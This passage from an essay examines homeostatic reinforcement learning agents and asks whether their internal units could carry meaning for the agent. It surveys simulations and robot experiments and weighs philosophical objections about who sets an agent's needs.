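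Maximising this reward also keeps the body close to its set points over time. For any path that ends at the set points,

$$\sum_t \gamma^t r_t = d(H_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t d(H_{t+1})$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A larger total reward requires a smaller total deviation. Without the discount ($\gamma = 1$), every path would earn the same total, however long the agent spent hungry on the way.

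In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, a bell rings before an animal gets cold, and the animal learns to shiver at the bell. Shivering first raises its temperature above the set point but reduces the later drop. An internal state that drove this shivering could be wrong in a way that matters to the animal. If the bell rang and no cold followed, shivering would leave the animal too warm, its drive would rise, and the negative reward would weaken the response.

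Naoto Yoshida and others have since trained deep networks this way, some for agents that see through a camera and control many joints, and have tested the approach on a real robot. Because the agent has to move to reach food, it learns to coordinate its whole body without any reward for moving. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) extends the theory to continuous time. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) applies it to how agents treat one another, and *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes that AI systems more generally should use estimates of their internal state as a main source of reward.

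*Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) shows that the information an agent needs can change from moment to moment. In the experiment, a simulated forager received noisy readings of its hunger, thirst and suffocation, and had a limited amount of precision to divide among them. It survived 41.4 per cent of trials when it sharpened the reading for its most urgent need and 19.9 per cent when it divided the precision evenly. It did worse still when it sharpened the reading for its least urgent need. A bit of information about thirst is therefore worth more to the agent when it is thirsty, and a single figure for meaningful information averages over such changes.

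### Has anyone looked at the hidden units?

Nobody appears to have searched the hidden units of a homeostatic agent for meaning. Yoshida and colleagues' review covers behaviour, learning and links to neuroscience, but describes no such analysis. Studying Grimbly and colleagues' forager would not answer the question, because it isn't a trained network. It plans with explicit probabilities for each need, which the researchers defined and named.

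Two studies of other agents come close to testing whether training produces units that track an agent's own needs. Cho and colleagues' simulated animal earned reward for staying alive and kept track of its hunger, but its wiring assigned one output to hunger from the start. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' foragers earned reward for meeting several bodily needs, but the researchers looked mainly for signals of position in their recurrent layer. A search for units that are meaningful to the agent would more naturally start with the activity in such a layer that tracks energy or thirst.

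Suppose a unit in a homeostatic agent responds to chargers. An experimenter could show the agent the same charger when the agent's battery is full and when it is low. If the unit responds only when the battery is low, "worth charging now" is a better label than "charger". Comparison with a second network, trained with a fixed reward for every charge, would show whether the difference comes from the agent's needs. The experimenter could then replace the unit's activity with its activity from other moments and measure how long the agent lasts. This would apply Kolchinsky and Wolpert's scrambling to a single unit while keeping its activity in the normal range. If other units can do the same job, the experimenter would again need to scramble them all together.

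### Who sets the needs?

Even if such a unit were found, a critic could still say that the need behind it belonged to the programmer. Grimbly and colleagues call the homeostatic reward "hand-designed", and someone has to choose the set points, the rate at which energy drains and the level at which the agent dies. Death in a simulation is a rule that ends the attempt, and the standing robot had such a rule too, which applied when its head dropped below half a metre. It is hard to see why one rule should give an agent a stake in survival and the other should not.

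Froese and Di Paolo (2008), in *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, considered a more demanding kind of simulation, one that models autopoiesis. Autopoiesis is the process by which a living system continually produces the parts it is made of. Even in a good model of this process, the computer keeps the simulated system in existence, and the computer would go on running if that system died.

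Like robots, animals didn't choose their needs. Evolution made mammals dependent on water, so if a need doesn't count when it comes from outside, mammals have no needs of their own. This is a good reply to anyone who objects only to where a robot's needs came from. *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025) argues for moving beyond the comparison with artifacts that has long framed the debate about purpose in living things.

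The better objection is that a robot's needs are not tied to the rest of the system as an animal's are. A programmer can change a robot's battery set point from 80 to 20 per cent, and the robot will start to avoid chargers while everything else works as before. Nobody could change a mammal's need for water that way, because nearly everything its cells do involves water. Even a physical robot that runs out of power can restart with the same weights after a recharge. This version of the strict view excludes the simulated agents and probably the real robots, but it would allow a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself.

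### Thoughts that do nothing for survival

The strict view works less well for people. Someone may know the distance to a far galaxy or the plot of a novel, and scrambling that knowledge would not shorten their life, so by Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure it would be meaningless to them. A firefighter who hears a child in a burning house and goes in is a harder case. The information is correct, but it lowers the firefighter's chance of survival, so its negative value would make it a case of misrepresentation. Choosing a larger system, such as the family or the town, might reverse the result, but then the meaning of the firefighter's thought depends on where a scientist draws the boundary.

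A defender could say that survival only has to give the whole creature a stake, and that its thoughts can then get their content from other goals. Barandiaran and Rama offer such an account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*. They explain error as a failure of coordination among an agent's goals and its learned ways of acting. Their main case is an infant who has often found a toy in one place and keeps reaching there after seeing someone hide it in another. The infant's life isn't at risk, but its reach conflicts with its goal. This error may have a simpler explanation, though. Pfeifer and Scheier report that it disappears when the infant sits with a weight on its arm or stands upright, which suggests that it comes from the mechanics of reaching.

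Homeostatic theories can relax the requirement too. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal that people treat financial targets as set points, so that money reduces a drive much as food does. But if any variable with a preferred value is enough, the standing robot's head height qualifies, with full stretch as its set point. A theory that requires a stake in survival would exclude the robot, but it would then need another way to account for the firefighter.
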